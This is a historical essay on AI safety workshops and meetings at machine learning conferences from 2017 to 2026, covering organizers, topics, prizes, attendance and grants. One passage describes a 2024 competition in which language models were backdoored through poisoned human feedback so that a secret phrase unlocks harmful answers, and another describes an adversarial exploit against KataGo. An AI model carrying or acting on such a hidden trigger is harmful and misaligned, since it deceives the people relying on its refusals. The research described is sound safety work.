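Dan Hendrycks stated a concern with catastrophe more explicitly than any earlier organizer. Posting as Dan H, he announced a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety and said that, as far as he and his colleagues knew, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had explicitly discussed existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future. The claim is plausible. The organizers of the 2017 alignment workshop wrote in their official description about machines with the wrong incentives, not about extinction.

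Hendrycks divided the subject into robustness, alignment, monitoring and systemic safety. The first two were familiar. Monitoring covered interpretability and the detection of bad behaviour, including hidden backdoors of the BadNets kind. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce wider risks, for example by strengthening computer defences. Robustness and alignment researchers could both place their work under these headings, as they could under the three headings of the New Orleans workshop.

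The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, far more than the single $1,000 prize that the 2017 security workshop had promised. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. Hendrycks, who had earlier preferred not to argue the case for alignment, now offered researchers money to work through the arguments themselves. This was a clever way to get specialists in areas such as image classification to read about extinction, but a prize essay is poor evidence of what its writer believes.

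The workshop met on 2 December 2022 and seems to have run only once. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh as speakers, two of whom had organized earlier workshops. NeurIPS (2022) also lists a social on machine learning safety under David Krueger, an organizer of the 2017 alignment workshop, and two others. On the Monday of that week, safety researchers held a day of discussions and short talks near the convention centre, at an exact location to be shared only with registered participants (*AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*).

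#### Why the names kept changing

The conferences gave organizers some reason to prefer a new title. ICLR's criteria for workshop proposals included whether a topic would break new ground or "merely reiterate tired, old debates". Places were competitive, but no more so than before. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, the NeurIPS workshop chairs, accepted 63 of 106 proposals (59 percent) in 2022, compared with an acceptance rate of 46 percent in 2019.

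Bo Li helped to organize Machine Learning and Computer Security in 2017 and Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems in 2021. In April 2022 she opened a workshop on Socially Responsible Machine Learning, which accepted 28 papers (ICLR, 2022). An insider would recognize the three workshops as one line of work with a continuing organizer, but they would seem unrelated to a new doctoral student.

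### SafeAI and AISafety

Two other workshop series, SafeAI and AISafety, did much better on names and publications. SafeAI is part of the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety is part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Both conferences cover all of AI, including planning, logic and robotics, and predate the current enthusiasm for deep learning.

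SafeAI first met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, three months before the Safe Machine Learning workshop. SafeAI's five organizers had already promised to "bridge short-term with long-term issues". Their call for the 2019 workshop listed side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and scalable oversight, all headings from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as well as the safety of general AI, certification, legal liability and experience from industry. One organizer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from Cambridge, and another, Mauricio Castillo-Effen, came from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

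The first programme was equally mixed. According to CSER, the keynote speakers included an official from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and sessions covered automated driving and general AI. Peter Eckersley, a co-author of SafeLife, gave an invited talk arguing that a general AI should not have a utility function, a single score that it always tries to increase.

SafeAI met every year until at least 2023. The 2022 workshop took place online over two days. Its organizers warned in their opening slides that it was probably possible to "harshly criticise any paper here today", because the workshop combined so many points of view. Each session had a discussant to review its papers in front of their authors.

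The fifth SafeAI workshop was held in Washington in February 2023. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that they received 48 submissions and accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters. Three of the five founding organizers were still on the committee of eight, so SafeAI passes the renewal test better than any workshop at ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS.

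Both groups were present. Ten of the 28 papers were in sessions on attacks, poisoned data and robustness. Two dealt with learning rewards from people, one of them co-written by Stuart Russell, who also took part in a panel on general AI and alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a paper on attackers who can see inside the agent they are trying to defeat. A third group may have been the largest: engineers who had certified dangerous machines for decades and wanted to do the same with machines that learn. The reviewers included people from Airbus, BMW, Audi, Renault and NASA, and one invited talk was about driverless regional trains. The workshops of 2016 to 2019 had rarely featured these engineers, apart from a talk or two on aircraft and cars.

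SafeAI's papers partly counted as publications. Two or three reviewers read each one, and CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings, published the volume permanently. Authors could opt out of the proceedings if they wanted to keep a paper for another venue. The organizers themselves compared CEUR-WS to a preprint server.

AISafety had much the same organizers and format. It first met in Macao in August 2019. In the computer science bibliography dblp, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* lists proceedings for Vienna in 2022 and for Macao again in 2023. The 2023 meeting was joint with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. CEUR-WS's *AISafety-SafeRL 2023* (2023) lists 14 editors, including Anqi Liu, who had spoken on distributional shift in Barcelona and at the 2017 alignment workshop.

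Interest then fell sharply. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that the August 2024 edition, held on the Korean island of Jeju, received 11 submissions and accepted 8 papers. None of the eight titles mentions objectives or alignment. AISafety is not among the 28 workshops listed by IJCAI (2025) or the 40 listed by IJCAI (2026). SafeAI's website still shows the call for 2023.

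These conferences continued to hold workshops on AI safety. IJCAI's 2026 list has four with "safe" or "safety" in the title, on AI agents, generative AI, machine-made content and robots. AAAI had one on datasets and evaluators of AI safety in 2025. A different workshop, also called SafeAI, met that year at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Its organizers wrote in their *Call for Papers* that there would be no formal proceedings, though they hoped to produce a special issue of a journal. A general workshop on AI safety made sense when a conference had room for only one, but by 2026 there were enough specialists to fill four, and the general workshop was no longer held.

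### The security researchers' own conference

Only the security researchers went on to found a full conference. The first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning met in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, and Papernot helped lead it. It met again in Toronto in 2024 and Copenhagen in 2025. IEEE, a professional society for engineers, publishes the proceedings, so a paper there is an ordinary peer-reviewed publication.

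The conference easily meets the first and third tests. Alignment is a smaller part of the programme. For a 2024 competition, Tramèr and his colleagues planted a backdoor in each of several language models by corrupting the human feedback used to train them. Each model refused harmful requests unless they included a secret phrase, which competitors had to find. This applies the BadNets attack to the method Christiano described at the 2017 alignment workshop, and it needs expertise from both fields.

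Workshops on attacks also continued elsewhere. *New Frontiers*, an ICML 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning, accepted six-page papers and two-page "blue sky" ideas about the future of the field. Authors could publish both in other venues.

### FAR AI's alignment workshops

The people most concerned with long-term risk increasingly met outside the conference programme. FAR AI has run alignment workshops since 2023. Attendance is by invitation, and the workshops are often held near a large conference, a day or two before it opens. FAR AI's *Past Events* page lists eight of them up to July 2026.

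| Date | Place | Nearby conference | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | – | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | – |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | – |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | – | – |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | – |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | – |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | – | more than 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | nearly 200 |

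Robustness was a regular topic at these meetings. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, gave a talk titled *AGI Safety* on the first day of the New Orleans workshop. He divided the field into oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance, and warned that robustness without oversight only makes a misdirected system more reliable.

Gleave's main example came from his team's work on the board game Go. KataGo, a free program, beats the strongest human players and wins about 98 percent of its games against DeepMind's AlphaZero. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it so that no empty point touches it. Gleave's colleague Kellin Pelrine let KataGo surround one of his groups, which left KataGo's stones in a ring. He then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo had several chances to save it but used none of them, because it treats such rings as safe.

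The team had found this weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo. That program still won 72 percent of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, a thousand times more than anyone would use against a human opponent. Extra searching helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. The result supports Uesato's and Ruderman's point that good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case, in a system that had been far better than people for years. Because Go has a clear score, the example concerns capability rather than objectives.

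#### Who gets in

FAR AI's workshops have kept the same name, and attendance has more than doubled since the first. The London workshop drew researchers, policymakers and people from industry, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes guests from leading AI companies, universities, governments and safety organizations. Anca Dragan, an organizer of the 2017 alignment workshop, now directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She spoke at the Santa Cruz workshop and called the series "my go-to event in alignment" in a testimonial on FAR AI's website.

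The meetings have almost no papers and consist of talks, discussions and private conversations. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a participant in the London workshop described having three or four arranged one-to-one meetings each day and many more over coffee. The organizers of the 2019 New Orleans workshop had hoped for this kind of conversation.

But admission is selective. The same participant belonged to a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1 percent of applicants, and estimated that about 15 percent of the fellows who applied to attend the workshop received invitations. The Seoul meeting was off the record by default, according to its event page. At an ICML workshop, anyone registered for that day could walk in from another workshop. A closed meeting lets organizers choose a good mix of people and lets employees of AI companies speak more freely. But it can't reach robustness researchers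 who had no intention of hearing about alignment, and reaching them had been much of the point of holding workshops at the large conferences.

#### What it cost

The table compares the $166,500 grant for the New Orleans workshop, which Good Ventures also lists, with Open Philanthropy's grants for conference workshops.

| Year | Meeting | Open Philanthropy's grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Machine Learning and Computer Security, NIPS | $6,771 |
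| 2020 | Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR | $3,500 |
| 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR | $3,000 |
| 2023 | New Orleans Alignment Workshop, before NeurIPS | $166,500 |
| 2025 | Technical AI governance workshop, ICML | $12,545 |

The 2023 grant is about 25 times the one for the 2017 security workshop and more than six times the other four combined, partly because FAR AI had no conference to supply its rooms. If 80 people came, as in San Francisco, the grant came to roughly $2,100 per person. The grants also differ in size because they paid for different things. In 2020, Open Philanthropy added a prize to an event that would have happened anyway, whereas in 2023 it funded a meeting whose organizers could choose the subject, speakers and guests. Organizers funded this way need a donor's support, but they don't have to convince conference chairs every year that their topic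 is new.

### 2025 and 2026

Safety workshops at the three machine learning conferences are more specialized than in 2016, when a single event would have covered subjects that now have their own workshops. The 2025 ICML workshop in Vancouver dealt with technical AI governance, the technical tools that regulators and companies need to check what AI systems do. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) says that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaborated on the workshop, which was meant to bring machine learning researchers and policy experts together. In the same year, ICLR had a workshop on alignment between people and AI, and NeurIPS had one on reverse-engineering neural networks.

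The main conferences also became more open to safety research. By 2025, ICLR had a subject area for submissions that included alignment, fairness, safety and privacy, and NeurIPS's call for papers mentioned safety. This changed the role of workshops. In 2016, a student with a good paper on learned objectives had few respectable places to send it, while a student in 2025 could submit to the main conference and use a workshop to show an early draft.

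Several people from the earlier workshops are still involved. Hendrycks has the longest unbroken record as an organizer. He helped run the ICML workshops through 2021, announced the NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and co-organized FAR AI's New Orleans meeting in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which he heads, partnered with FAR AI on a workshop in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 about how to verify what AI developers are doing. It was held alongside a leading computer security conference, where security researchers were already gathered. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped organize the Safe Machine Learning workshop in 2019, was working on interpretability at FAR AI by 2023.

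Others took part as speakers or authors. Hadfield-Menell spoke at New Orleans in 2023, and Owain Evans, who spoke at the 2017 alignment workshop, was on the programme in Seoul in 2026. Adrian Weller, who served on four of the earlier committees, co-wrote one paper at each of the 2020 and 2021 ICLR workshops and one at the last ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness. All three were about fairness or explaining a model's uncertainty.
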